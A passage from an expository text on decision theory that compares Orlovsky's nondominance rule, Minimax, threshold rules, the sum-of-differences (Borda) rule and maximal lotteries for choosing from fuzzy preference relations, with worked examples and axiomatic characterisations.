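Acyclicity does not guarantee a pairwise winner if the menu is infinite. Suppose an agent can name any whole number of pounds and receive it, and it prefers more money to less to degree 1. These preferences contain no cycle, but every amount loses by a margin of 1 to the amount £1 larger. Every amount therefore has a nondominance degree of 0. Since 0 is then the highest degree, the nondominated set contains every amount, including £1, so the rule does not narrow the choice.

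Montero and Tejada replace acyclicity with a more general property, "foundation", and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for unfuzzy nondominated alternatives to exist, whether or not the set is finite. They base it on classical results about crisp relations, where the corresponding property rules out endless sequences of options, each better than the last, like the one in the money example.

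Orlovsky took a different approach to infinite sets in his 1978 conference chapter, showing that unfuzzy nondominated solutions exist under some weak topological conditions, even if the set of alternatives is itself fuzzy. Conditions of this type usually exclude menus such as "any sum below £100", which is bounded but has no largest member.

### Orlovski's caution

Orlovski gives an example in which four options have nondominance degrees of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. An analyst could suggest the third option as a rational choice, but Orlovski warns against offering only the highest-scoring option, because the decision-maker may know more than the table contains.

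For example, the four options might be flats, and the table might come from a survey about size and location. The third flat does best, but the buyer's sister may live next door to the second. If the analyst gives the buyer all four degrees, she can see that the second flat's worst defeat is 0.4 and the third's is 0.2, and decide whether living near her sister makes up for the difference. She wouldn't know how much she would give up by choosing the second if the analyst told her only to choose the third.

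In a second example, the degrees are 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and Orlovski says only that the fourth option is definitely nondominated. His reason for caution seems to apply here too, since a degree of 1 means that no rival is ahead in the table, and the table may omit something the decision-maker knows.

### A top degree below 1

If no action on a finite menu reaches a degree of 1, the menu has no pairwise winner, so the table must contain a cycle. Orlovski's first example and example B therefore both contain one. A cycle doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is confused, because a group can produce one even if each member is consistent, as the three doctors in the previous section showed.

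The meaning of a degree depends on what the entries measure. If they are shares of a panel, and the two entries for each pair add up to 1, the share that prefers an action's strongest rival is 1 − N/2. In example B, this is 60% for y and 80% for x. Any degree below 1 means that a majority would rather have some other particular action, and choosing y keeps that majority as small as possible.

Orlovski gives a similar interpretation for options compared on several equally important criteria. Suppose an analyst averages four crisp preference relations, one for each criterion. If an action has a degree of 3/4, the criteria on which a rival is better can outnumber those on which the action is better by at most one. So if a rival is better on two criteria, the action must be better on at least one of the other two.

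Sometimes the degrees do not narrow the choice. With the three doctors' rankings, each option loses to one rival by a margin of 1/3, so every option has a degree of 2/3 and the nondominated set is the whole menu.

Navarrete and colleagues accept that the highest degree may be too small for a credible choice. They suggest setting a minimum degree and treating actions as equally acceptable if their degrees are within a small distance of the highest, but they do not specify the minimum or the distance. If this does not leave a single action, they recommend studying the preferences again and warn against eliminating actions because of differences that are only apparent. Orlovsky similarly lets the analyst or decision-maker settle for a lower degree, within their own tolerances, if no ideal solution exists.

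An agent with time to reconsider can use the margins to see which comparisons to check. In example B, y stays on top as long as x's lead over y (0.2) is smaller than both y's lead over z (0.4) and z's lead over x (0.6). The agent should recheck x against y and y against z, because fairly small errors there could change the choice. An error in z's lead over x would have to be larger than 0.4 to change it on its own.

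If the agent has to act immediately, y is a reasonable choice, provided that a larger margin means a stronger objection. If the margins measure only how easy the options are to compare, the smallest defeat in the table could be the most harmful one in practice.

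## How much of the grading the nondominated set uses

In example B, Orlovsky's rule picks y because y's defeat is the smallest, so the choice depends on the sizes of the margins. If a relation is acyclic, the choice depends only on which of the two entries for each pair is larger. Wherever one entry is larger, an analyst could change it to 1 and the other to 0 without affecting any choice.

### Why only the direction counts

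Montero and Tejada proved that every menu has a pairwise winner in a finite acyclic relation, so the nondominated set is the set of pairwise winners. To find them, the agent only has to check which entry is larger in each pair.

Bouyssou expresses this with a crisp relation R*, which holds when x is ahead of y or level with it:

x R* y if and only if R(x, y) ≥ R(y, x)

For an acyclic relation, Orlovsky's rule returns every action x on the menu such that x R* y for every y on the menu. Two acyclic tables with the same R* therefore lead to the same choice from every menu, no matter how much their entries differ.

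In example A, we can vary the degree of preference for a over b and leave the other comparisons alone:

| R(a, b) | R(b, a) | Nondominance degrees of a, b, c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1, 0.10, 0.10 | a |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1, 0.90, 0.10 | a |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 0.10 | a and b |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.98, 1, 0.10 | b |

Raising R(a, b) from 0.55 to 0.95 does not affect the choice, but lowering it from 0.55 to 0.49 changes the choice from a to b. The increase does lower b's nondominance degree, from 0.90 to 0.10. An analyst who shows the agent the full list of degrees, as Orlovski recommends, therefore keeps some of the information that the choice set leaves out.

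With only two options, the jump at equality is hard to avoid. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) restates Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that a voting rule must be majority voting if it treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter break a tie by changing sides. A rule that returns both options whenever the lead is small would instead jump at the point where a lead stops counting as small. *On the structure of simple preference-based choice functions* (Pattanaik and Sengupta, 2000) characterises two broad classes of rules, ratio rules and difference rules, for menus of at most two options.

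An advantage of ignoring the sizes is that the rule works even when the degrees are words such as "a little" and "much", provided the relation is acyclic. In that case, the rule depends only on which of the two words for a pair is stronger.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Choosing and Ranking on the Basis of Fuzzy Preference Relations*, make a similar point about a related rule, "min in favour", which chooses the action whose lowest entry against any rival is highest. They discuss tables produced by methods such as ELECTRE III, which compares options on several criteria. The numbers in such a table may not mean anything beyond their order, so Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest that using only the order may be "a principle of prudence".

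### Conditions for a choice rule

Theorists show what distinguishes a rule from its competitors with an **axiomatic characterisation**, a list of conditions that only that rule satisfies in full. In the following conditions, from the work on Orlovsky's rule, C(A) is the set of actions that a rule returns from menu A.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise strict dominance | If x is ahead of y, the rule returns only x from the menu of the two | R(x, y) > R(y, x) ⇒ C({x, y}) = {x} |
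| Pairwise weak dominance | If x is ahead of y or level with it, the rule returns x from the menu of the two, perhaps along with y | R(x, y) ≥ R(y, x) ⇒ x ∈ C({x, y}) |
| α (contraction) | If the rule returns x from a menu, it also returns x from any smaller menu that contains x | x ∈ A ⊆ B and x ∈ C(B) ⇒ x ∈ C(A) |
| α2 (pairwise form of α) | If the rule returns x from a menu, it also returns x from every pair made up of x and another action on that menu | x ∈ C(A) ⇒ x ∈ C({x, y}) for all y ∈ A |
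| γ2 (expansion) | If the rule returns x from every such pair, it also returns x from the whole menu | x ∈ C({x, y}) for all y ∈ A ⇒ x ∈ C(A) |
| β (expansion) | If the rule returns both x and y from a menu, then from any larger menu it returns both or neither | x, y ∈ C(A) and A ⊆ B ⇒ [x ∈ C(B) ⇔ y ∈ C(B)] |

These conditions are natural for an agent with a complete ranking. The best restaurant in England is also the best restaurant in its own town, which is an instance of α. If two restaurants tie for best in a town, then either both or neither are among the best in England, as β requires.

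The two dominance conditions are independent. A rule that always returns both options satisfies weak but not strict dominance, and a rule that breaks every tie alphabetically satisfies strict but not weak dominance.

### Banerjee's claim and its correction

As Bouyssou restates it, Banerjee (1993) claimed in *Rational choice under fuzzy preferences* that, for relations that satisfy Banerjee-transitivity, Orlovsky's rule is the only one that satisfies pairwise strict dominance, pairwise weak dominance and β.

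Bouyssou found a simple counterexample in 1997. His rule agrees with Orlovsky's on menus of two actions and returns the whole menu if there are three or more. It satisfies both dominance conditions, because these only concern pairs, and it satisfies β, because it never drops an action from a larger menu. But it differs from Orlovsky's rule in example A, where it returns a, b and c from the full menu even though b is ahead of c by 0.90.

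The rule is absurd because it returns c from the full menu but not from the menu of b and c. This violates α. According to Bouyssou, Banerjee wrongly assumed in the proof that every choice rule satisfies α.

The corrected result is that, for all acyclic relations, a choice rule satisfies pairwise strict dominance, pairwise weak dominance, α2 and γ2 if and only if it is Orlovsky's rule. It is easy to check that Orlovsky's rule satisfies these conditions, since it returns the pairwise winners. The proof that no other rule does has two steps.

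1. The rule must return every pairwise winner. If x is a pairwise winner, weak dominance requires the rule to return x from every pair that it forms with another action on the menu. By γ2, the rule must then return x from the whole menu.
2. The rule cannot return anything else. Suppose it returns x from a menu on which y is ahead of x. By α2, it must also return x from the menu of x and y. But strict dominance requires it to return only y from that menu, which is a contradiction.

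Bouyssou also gives a version closer to Banerjee's original claim. For Banerjee-transitive relations, β can replace γ2, so strict dominance, weak dominance, α2 and β are enough.

This version does not extend to all acyclic relations. The agent who cannot compare a painting with either $1,000 or $1,010 has an acyclic relation, but Orlovsky's rule violates β on it. When only the painting and $1,000 are available, the rule returns both, because the margin between them is zero. When $1,010 is added, the rule still returns the painting but drops the $1,000.

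### How little the fuzziness adds

Every condition in the corrected characterisation depends only on which of two entries is larger, or on how choices from different menus relate to each other. Bouyssou concludes that, for acyclic relations, Orlovsky's rule makes little use of the fuzziness of R. The characterisation mostly restates known facts about the best elements of a crisp relation, here R*. He thinks this also explains why Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles found so many attractive properties in the rule when they applied it to max-min transitive relations, which are always acyclic.

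Bouyssou also concludes that, under certain conditions, a fuzzy preference relation can explain very little about someone's observed choices that a crisp one cannot. The relation must be acyclic, and the choice rule, which need not be Orlovsky's, must satisfy weak dominance and γ2. All the rules that researchers had proposed satisfied weak dominance.

Weak dominance and γ2 together require the rule to return every pairwise winner, and an acyclic relation has at least one on each menu. So if the rule always returns exactly one action, that action must be the pairwise winner, and the crisp relation R* explains the choices equally well. The fuzzy account could add something only when the rule returns several actions, some of which are not pairwise winners.

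Bouyssou says the economist has to give up either acyclicity or γ2 to explain more behaviour. Orlovsky's rule satisfies γ2 for every fuzzy relation, so with this rule the economist can explain more only by giving up acyclicity.

### What the rule uses in a cycle

In example B, Orlovsky's rule returns y from the full menu but x when only x and y are available. This violates α2, so the corrected characterisation does not apply. Bouyssou considered Orlovsky's rule very reasonable even for cyclic relations, but he left its characterisation as an open problem and expected the solution to lead to "truly fuzzy" results.

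Voting theorists have since solved part of the problem. If the degrees are shares of voters, Orlovsky's rule is the voting rule called Minimax, which chooses the candidate whose largest defeat is smallest. With three candidates, a small electorate shows why the sizes of the defeats should matter:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | x, y, z |
| 5 | y, z, x |
| 4 | z, x, y |

Here x leads y by 2 votes, y leads z by 4, and z leads x by 6. This is the cycle in example B with smaller margins in the same proportions.

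We can now impose two conditions on the rule. If one candidate beats all the others, the rule must return only that candidate. If the rule returns a candidate, it must still return that candidate after we add a voter who ranks that candidate first. Holliday and Pacuit call the second condition **positive involvement**.

Suppose a rule returns x, and then five new voters arrive who rank x first, z second and y third. Positive involvement requires the rule to keep x. But z now leads both x and y by 1 vote, so the rule must return only z, which means it should not have returned x before the new voters arrived.

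If the rule returned z instead, adding three voters who rank z first, y second and x third would lead to the same kind of contradiction, because y would then lead both z and x by 1 vote. That leaves only y, the choice of Orlovsky's rule.

Holliday and Pacuit extend this argument to all elections with three candidates. They add the conditions that the rule treats voters alike and candidates alike, and that a winner becomes the only winner if one voter moves it from last place to first. The winners must also stay the same if every ballot is duplicated, or if one voter with each possible ranking is added. Any rule that satisfies these conditions must choose from the Minimax winners, though it may break ties between them.

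Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, reach a similar result in a different way. They study rules that elect a candidate who beats all the others whenever there is one, and that give the same result if the electorate doubles. With three candidates, the only such rules under which no voter can gain by staying at home are Minimax and its refinements. Minimax is the only one of these that also satisfies a continuity condition, under which a very small group of voters can do no more than break ties.

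These results answer Bouyssou's question for three actions when the degrees come from voters. Their conditions concern what happens when voters join the election or change their rankings, so the results don't carry over directly to one person's hesitation. Holliday and Pacuit left open whether their conditions still single out Minimax and its refinements when there are more than three candidates.

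Sengupta characterised a family of "binary" rules for fuzzy relations, including Orlovsky's. In choice theory, "binary" usually means that choices from pairs determine choices from larger menus. Orlovsky's rule lacks this property when there are cycles, because changing the margin sizes in example B can change the choice from the full menu without changing any choice from a pair. If Sengupta uses "binary" in that sense, his result does not solve the cyclic case.

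Bouyssou and Pirlot come closer. They prove that min in favour is the only rule on all fuzzy relations, cyclic ones included, that satisfies three conditions:

- its choices depend only on the order of the degrees;
- if it returns an action from every table in a sequence that approaches some limit, it also returns that action from the limit;
- if some actions in a crisp table are at least as good as all the others, it returns only such actions.

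When the two entries for each pair add up to 1, min in favour makes the same choices as Orlovsky's rule, because the lowest entry in a row then belongs to the rival with the largest lead or, if no rival leads, the smallest deficit. But the proof relies on crisp tables in which both entries for a pair can be 0, so it does not show that Orlovsky's rule is the only one that satisfies the conditions on tables where each pair's entries add up to 1.

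#### The order of the margins

Even in a cycle, Orlovsky's rule uses the order of the margins but ignores how much they differ. Changing the margins in example B from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99 leaves y as the choice. Holliday and Pacuit call this property **ordinal margin invariance**.

With four actions, the rule can choose one that loses to all the others. Suppose we add to example B an action w that loses to x, y and z by 0.1 each. The nondominance degree of w is 0.9, higher than y's 0.8, so the rule returns w. Holliday and Pacuit prove that some attractive conditions make such results unavoidable. With up to four candidates, a rule must sometimes elect a candidate who loses to all the others if it has ordinal margin invariance, treats candidates alike, satisfies positive involvement, responds to voters in the ways described above and limits the effect of losing candidates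 on the result.

Whether w is a bad choice depends on what the degrees measure. If they are shares of a panel, no majority against w is larger than 55%, while every other action faces a larger one, so the panel might accept w as a compromise.

The rule also uses the margin between the two entries instead of the entries themselves. This matters if voters leave some candidates unranked, because the two shares for a pair then may not add up to 1. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, compare Minimax with a version that measures a defeat by the number of votes for the winner of the comparison. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of Minneapolis City Council, the usual version selects a candidate named Arab and the other selects one named Worlobach.

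#### How often the sizes can matter

Ding and colleagues also count elections in which no candidate beats all the others:

| Collection | Average number of voters | Elections with no such candidate |
|---|---|---|
| PrefLib Politics | 44,578 | 1 of 364 (0.3%) |
| Otis 2022 | 74,840 | 2 of 458 (0.4%) |
| Stable Voting | 8.8 | 205 of 974 (21%) |
| CIVS | 26.7 | 6,050 of 22,477 (27%) |

In all the other elections, Orlovsky's rule would ignore the sizes of the margins. The percentages are upper limits on how often sizes could matter, because they include elections in which a candidate ties with one rival and beats the rest. That candidate is still a pairwise winner as defined here, and ties are more likely in small electorates. The figures don't measure how often a single person's graded preferences form a cycle.

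### From choices back to degrees

Economists often work in the opposite direction, from observed choices to the preferences that could explain them. In the standard theory of **revealed preference**, Paul Samuelson's Weak Axiom requires that someone who picks x when y is available does not pick y from another menu that contains x.

In *Fuzzy revealed preference theory*, Basu (1984) reworked this theory for people whose choices are exact but whose preferences are fuzzy. Economists had already allowed for indeterminate preferences by leaving some pairs unranked. Basu objected that this leaves no room for tentative judgements, because each pair is either clearly ranked or not ranked at all. He also proposed treating rationality as a matter of degree, so that a person who violates the Weak Axiom "everywhere" is totally irrational, while one who violates it only occasionally is rational to a degree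 between 0 and 1.

In example B, an agent that follows Orlovsky's rule violates the Weak Axiom once, because removing z changes its choice from y to x. Orlovsky's rule and a fuzzy relation can explain these choices, but no crisp relation can if the agent always picks an action at least as good as every other on the menu.

With three actions, grading doubles the number of patterns of behaviour that can be explained, from 6 to 12. An agent that always picks exactly one action has 2 possible choices from each of the three pairs and 3 from the full menu, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. A crisp relation explains 6 of them, one for each ranking of the actions. Orlovsky's rule explains the same 6 with acyclic fuzzy relations and another 6 with cyclic ones. If the choices from pairs form a cycle, any choice from the full menu fits, because we can assume that the chosen action has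 the smallest defeat.

The other 12 patterns remain unexplained. For example, a customer might choose a small coffee over either a medium or a large when offered only two sizes, but choose a medium when offered all three. The small coffee is a pairwise winner, so Orlovsky's rule would return it from the full menu, whatever the degrees of preference.

A different choice rule could explain the customer's behaviour. If a, b and c in example A are the small, medium and large coffees, a rule that adds up each action's margins would choose a from {a, b} and from {a, c}, but b from the full menu. Whether fuzzy preferences can explain a set of choices therefore depends on the rule. *Exact choice and fuzzy preferences* (Dutta, Panda and Pattanaik, 1986) considers several ways of deriving an exact choice set from a fuzzy ordering, and examines when choices can be explained under each. *Rational choice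 based on vague preferences* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for explaining exact choices by preferences whose degrees cannot all be ranked.

#### What an observer can learn

Suppose an observer knows that an agent follows Orlovsky's rule and sees the choice set from every menu. The observer can recover all of R* from the choice sets for pairs, since the rule returns both actions if they are level and only the leading one otherwise. If the relation is acyclic, larger menus add no information, because R* already determines the choices from them.

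Three actions form three pairs, each with three possible states (ahead, behind or level), so R* has 27 possible versions, of which 2 are cycles. The infinitely many acyclic tables therefore produce only 25 different patterns of choice sets. In example A, the observer would learn that a is ahead of both b and c and that b is ahead of c, but not that b's lead over c is nine times as large as the other two leads.

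An observer learns slightly more from a cycle. If the agent picks y from the full menu in example B, the observer can infer that x's lead over y is the smallest of the three margins, but not how small it is or which of the other two is larger.

In practice, the observer sees actions, not choice sets, and so learns even less. An agent that picks *a* from the menu of *a* and *b* may prefer it to *b*, or may consider them equally good and have picked arbitrarily. If the agent later picks *b* from the same menu, this suggests a tie, but only if its preferences have not changed.

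Some researchers avoid the loss by making choice a matter of degree. *On the role of acyclicity in the study of rationality* examines two standard ways of deriving a fuzzy choice function from a fuzzy preference relation and finds that properties such as acyclicity and completeness are enough to make the function rational in the sense used in that literature. A fuzzy choice function can preserve differences that an ordinary choice set loses, but an agent that has to act must still use it to choose a single action.

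## Thresholds, sums of margins and lotteries

In example A, Orlovsky's rule ignores b's large lead over c because a is slightly ahead of both. An agent that wants the sizes of its preferences to count can instead require a minimum degree of preference over every rival, add up the margins, or draw an action at random with probabilities that depend on the margins.

### Requiring a minimum degree

Under a **threshold rule**, the agent fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and keeps an action x if R(x, y) is at least α for every rival y. (This number has nothing to do with condition α, the requirement about smaller menus.) Only the lowest entry in each row matters:

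| Example A | Lowest entry | Example B | Lowest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | x | 0.2 |
| b | 0.45 | y | 0.4 |
| c | 0.05 | z | 0.3 |

In example A, α = 0.45 keeps a and b, α = 0.5 keeps only a, and α = 0.6 keeps nothing. In example B, any α above 0.4 keeps nothing.

An empty result can be useful. If the entries are degrees of certainty and no treatment passes a threshold of 0.9, a doctor might order more tests. But a threshold that can reject every option does not give a choice rule for an agent that has to act now.

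A threshold α of 1/2 or less always keeps at least one action from a finite menu if the relation is connected and max-min transitive. Barrett and Salles call a relation connected if the two entries for each pair add up to at least 1. One of the two entries is then at least 1/2, so at least one action in each pair passes against the other. Connectedness alone is not enough, because example B is connected and α = 0.5 keeps nothing. Adding max-min transitivity makes the crisp relation "R(x, y) is at least α" transitive, as Bouyssou notes, so some action passes against all the others. Above 1/2, the guarantee fails even for two actions, since α = 0.6 rejects both if each entry is 0.5.

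A threshold ignores how far each entry is above or below α. With α = 0.45 in example A, lowering R(b, a) from 0.45 to 0.44 removes b, but lowering R(b, c) from 0.95 to 0.60 has no effect. The rule also compares each entry with a fixed number instead of with the opposite entry, so it can keep b even though a is ahead of b.

Sengupta connects thresholds with Orlovsky's rule through a family that he calls the "α satisfying" rule. With α = 1 it is Orlovsky's rule, and with α at or below 1/2 it coincides with the threshold rule, which the literature calls M_α. The following formula, reconstructed from those two cases, keeps x if for every rival y

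R(x, y) ≥ α or R(x, y) ≥ R(y, x)

When α = 1, the left-hand test is redundant, because an entry of 1 is never smaller than the opposite entry. The formula then keeps exactly the pairwise winners, as Orlovsky's rule does on acyclic relations. When α is at most 1/2 and the relation is connected, the right-hand test is redundant, because the larger of two opposite entries is already at least 1/2.

Values of α between 1/2 and 1 make a difference only if the two entries for some pair add up to more than 1, as they do for the listener with 0.8 for the Berg recording and 0.6 for the Juilliard. With α = 0.6, the formula keeps both recordings, and with α = 0.7 it keeps only the Berg. With α = 0.9, it still keeps the Berg because it has the higher entry, while a plain threshold would reject both.

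Since the formula tests pairs one at a time, it satisfies α2 and γ2, the conditions that link choices from pairs with choices from larger menus. It also satisfies weak dominance. But it can violate strict dominance, because with α = 0.45 it returns both a and b from the menu {a, b}. A low threshold therefore suits an agent looking for any action that is good enough, but not one that wants the better of two actions.

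#### Lowering the threshold until something passes

The agent can also start with a high threshold and lower it until at least one action passes. This gives Bouyssou and Pirlot's "min in favour" rule, which chooses a in example A and y in example B.

Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the rule with a table of four options. With the options relabelled, it makes a useful third example, because its pairs of entries do not add up to 1:

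**Example C**

| | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **e** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **f** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **g** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lowest entries are 0.4 for d, 0.3 for e, 0.4 for f and 0.2 for g, so the rule returns d and f. Orlovsky's rule returns only f, which loses to g by 0.1 and to no other action, whereas d loses to f by 0.3.

The lowest entries are a poor guide to the runner-up. They rank e above g, but if d and f become unavailable, g beats e by 0.8 to 0.3. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore distinguish ranking the options by their scores from applying the rule again to the options that remain. Someone choosing a flat from a shortlist should rerun the comparison when the best flats have gone, instead of moving down the original list.

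### Adding up the margins

The **sum-of-differences rule** adds up each action's margins against all its rivals and chooses the action with the highest total:

SD(x) = sum over all rivals y of [R(x, y) − R(y, x)]

| Example A | Sum | Example B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | x | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| b | −0.10 + 0.90 = 0.80 | y | −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 |
| c | −0.10 − 0.90 = −1.00 | z | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

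In example A, b's large lead over c outweighs its small defeat by a, so the rule chooses b. In example B, y and z tie.

If the table is crisp, the rule becomes the Copeland rule, and an action's sum is the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. If we keep only the direction of each comparison in example A, the Copeland scores are 2 for a, 0 for b and −2 for c, so a wins. In example B every action scores 0, so all three tie.

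If the degrees are shares of voters, the sum-of-differences rule is the Borda rule, under which each voter gives an action one point for every action ranked below it. The 100 judges in example A give b 140 points, a 110 and c 50. Dividing by 100, doubling and subtracting 2 turns these into the sums 0.80, 0.20 and −1.00. (Some reward models also rank responses as the Borda rule does.)

The Borda rule tends to favour an option that does fairly well on every criterion. Shvydun (2015), in *Normative Properties of Multi-Criteria Choice Procedures and Their Superpositions*, gives an example with four options ranked on eight criteria. Two options come first on three criteria each and get 11 and 10 points. The Borda winner gets 15 points, although it comes first on only two.

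### Bouyssou's theorem

Bouyssou, in *A Note on the Sum of Differences Choice Function*, proves that the sum-of-differences rule is the only choice rule that satisfies three conditions on all fuzzy relations:

- Neutrality: renaming the actions changes only the names in the result.
- Strong monotonicity: if the rule returns x, and x then improves against any rival, however slightly, the rule returns x alone.
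- Independence of circuits: the choice stays the same if the same amount is added to both entries for a pair, or to all three entries around a cycle, R(x, y), R(y, z) and R(z, x). Subtraction works in the same way, as long as all the entries stay between 0 and 1.

Neutrality is hard to dispute if the actions' names carry no information. Strong monotonicity is much more demanding, as Bouyssou acknowledges. It requires that raising R(y, x) from 0.40 to 0.41 in example B break the tie between y and z. Orlovsky's rule violates this condition, because if a and b are level in example A, it returns both, and raising a's support against c from 0.55 to 0.60 does not make a the only choice.

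Independence of circuits has two consequences. First, the rule can use only the margins, because adding the same amount to both entries for a pair leaves the margin unchanged and must not affect the result. Second, the result must stay the same when equal amounts are added around a longer cycle, such as to the entries for x against y, y against z, and z against x. This changes the margins, but each action gains against one rival exactly what it loses against another.

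The proof that no other rule satisfies the three conditions has these steps:

1. Bouyssou shows that if two tables give every action the same sum, a series of such adjustments turns one table into the other. The choice can therefore depend only on the sums.
2. By neutrality, the rule must treat actions with equal sums alike.
3. Suppose the rule returned b although a had a higher sum. We could then improve b at a's expense until they had exchanged sums. By strong monotonicity, b would be the only choice. But the new sums are the same as if a and b had exchanged names in the old table, so by neutrality the rule must now return a, which is a contradiction.

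Other rules also qualify if ordinary monotonicity replaces strong monotonicity, so that an improved action only has to stay in the choice set. One returns every action whose sum is within a fixed distance of the highest sum. With a distance of 0.6, it would return both a and b in example A. This rule may suit an agent whose preference degrees are rough estimates.

#### What the rule discards

The sum-of-differences rule uses every margin, but it still loses information. We can split each margin in example A into two parts. To get the part that a single score per action can explain, divide each sum by the number of actions, which gives 0.07 for a, 0.27 for b and −0.33 for c, and take the differences between these scores. What remains is a balanced cycle:

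| Comparison | Margin | Difference between scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| c over a | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

The scores put b ahead of a by 0.20. The panel still prefers a to b, entirely because of the remainder, which the sum-of-differences rule leaves out.

A larger panel shows why one might want to ignore it. Suppose 60 more judges join the original 100, and 20 of them rank the actions b, a, c, 20 rank them a, c, b, and 20 rank them c, b, a. Among the new judges, each action comes first, second and third equally often. Yet b now leads a by 85 votes to 75, and Orlovsky's rule switches from a to b. The sum-of-differences rule chooses b with or without the new judges. If adding a group balanced in this way should not change the result, this example counts in favour of adding up margins.

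The objection is that 55 of the original 100 judges prefer a to b, but adding up margins overrides them because of how a and b compare with c. A panel choosing a winner by majority would have trouble explaining this to those 55 judges.

### What happens when c is removed

If c becomes unavailable in example A, a's sum is 0.10 and b's is −0.10, so the agent switches from b to a. The presence of c determined the agent's choice even though the agent did not want c. The rule therefore violates condition α. It also violates γ2, because a wins both of its pairs but loses on the full menu.

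Someone who controls the menu can exploit this. A manager who wants the panel to choose b can add hopeless proposals like c, which b beats by a much larger margin than a does. Each such proposal adds 0.90 to b's sum and only 0.10 to a's.

The problem disappears if each action has a value on a single scale and every margin is the difference between two values. The action with the highest value then has the highest sum on every menu and is also the pairwise winner, so the rule agrees with Orlovsky's. Example A does not fit such a scale because a is 0.10 above b and b is 0.90 above c, which would put a 1.00 above c, but its margin over c is only 0.10.

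The rule also requires degrees that an agent can meaningfully add, which excludes degrees given as words. Bouyssou points out that independence of circuits, unlike the other two conditions, uses the sizes of the numbers. Even numerical margins can mislead, as in the example of the two physiotherapy clinics. If b's lead over c is large only because the two are easy to compare, it should not outweigh b's defeat by a.

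#### Sums with a check on pairs

Some voting rules use sums but still choose any action that beats all the others. Shvydun describes the Black procedure, which chooses such an action if there is one and otherwise applies the Borda rule. When we apply it to the tables of degrees, it chooses a in example A and ties y and z in example B.

J. M. Baldwin's procedure, also in Shvydun's list, removes the action with the lowest Borda count, recalculates the counts and repeats. In example A, it removes c and then b, leaving a. In example B, it removes x, and y then beats z. An action that beats every rival always survives. Its sum of margins is positive in every round, and the sums add up to zero, so some other action has a lower sum.

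Baldwin's procedure therefore makes the same choices as Orlovsky's rule in both examples, though it uses the sums to reach them. It also has the same weakness when there is a cycle, since removing z from example B changes its choice from y to x.

### Choosing by lottery

An agent can also assign a probability to each action and let chance decide. Suppose the probabilities are p(x), p(y) and so on. The lottery's expected margin against a fixed action y is

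sum over all actions x of p(x) × [R(x, y) − R(y, x)]

A **maximal lottery** is a lottery whose expected margin is at least zero against every action on the menu. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail.

The definition can be understood as a game in which two players each secretly name an action, and the player whose action is less preferred pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of naming actions at random that does not lose money on average, whatever the opponent does. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can guarantee a profit, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that such a lottery always exists. Linear programming can find one efficiently.

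#### The lottery in example B

Write X, Y and Z for the probabilities of x, y and z. The expected margin must be at least zero against each action:

- Against x: 0.6Z − 0.2Y ≥ 0, so Y is at most 3Z.
- Against y: 0.2X − 0.4Z ≥ 0, so X is at least 2Z.
- Against z: 0.4Y − 0.6X ≥ 0, so Y is at least 1.5X.

The last two conditions imply that Y is at least 3Z. Since Y is also at most 3Z, Y equals 3Z and X equals 2Z. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent chooses x with probability 1/3, y with probability 1/2 and z with probability 1/6.

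In a cycle of three actions, the lottery chooses each action with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here y is the most likely choice because the margin between x and z is the largest. If the margins changed from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99, the probability of y would rise from 50% to about 97%. Orlovsky's rule would choose y in both cases. If all the margins were divided by ten, the lottery would stay the same, because it depends only on their ratios.

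One draw gives almost no information about these ratios. Over many draws, an observer who knew the rule could estimate the probabilities and work out that the margins are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, but not whether they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06.

Some versions discard even the ratios. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that several researchers, including Kreweras, replaced each margin with its sign before calculating the lottery. In example B, every win would then count equally, and each action would get a probability of 1/3.

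#### The lottery in example A

In example A, the lottery that always chooses a has an expected margin of 0.10 against both b and c. No other lottery is maximal, because any lottery that gives b or c some probability has a negative expected margin against a. The agent therefore chooses a every time, and b's lead over c has no effect.

A maximal lottery always gives probability 1 to an action that beats every rival. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives an example with 900 voters and three alternatives, in which the first alternative beats each of the others by 600 votes to 300. The maximal lottery gives it probability 1, although 300 voters rank it last.

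Randomising therefore does not by itself preserve the degrees of preference. If a's support against b in example A falls from 0.55 to 0.49, the probability of choosing a drops from 1 to 0, the same sudden change as under Orlovsky's rule. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a maximal lottery as a randomised analogue of a candidate who beats every other candidate.

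#### Reasons to use a lottery

Maximal lotteries avoid some problems with sums. Removing an action with probability zero does not change the lottery, because its expected margin against each remaining action is still at least zero. In example A, removing c leaves the choice at a. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists this kind of consistency between menus among the properties maximal lotteries guarantee.

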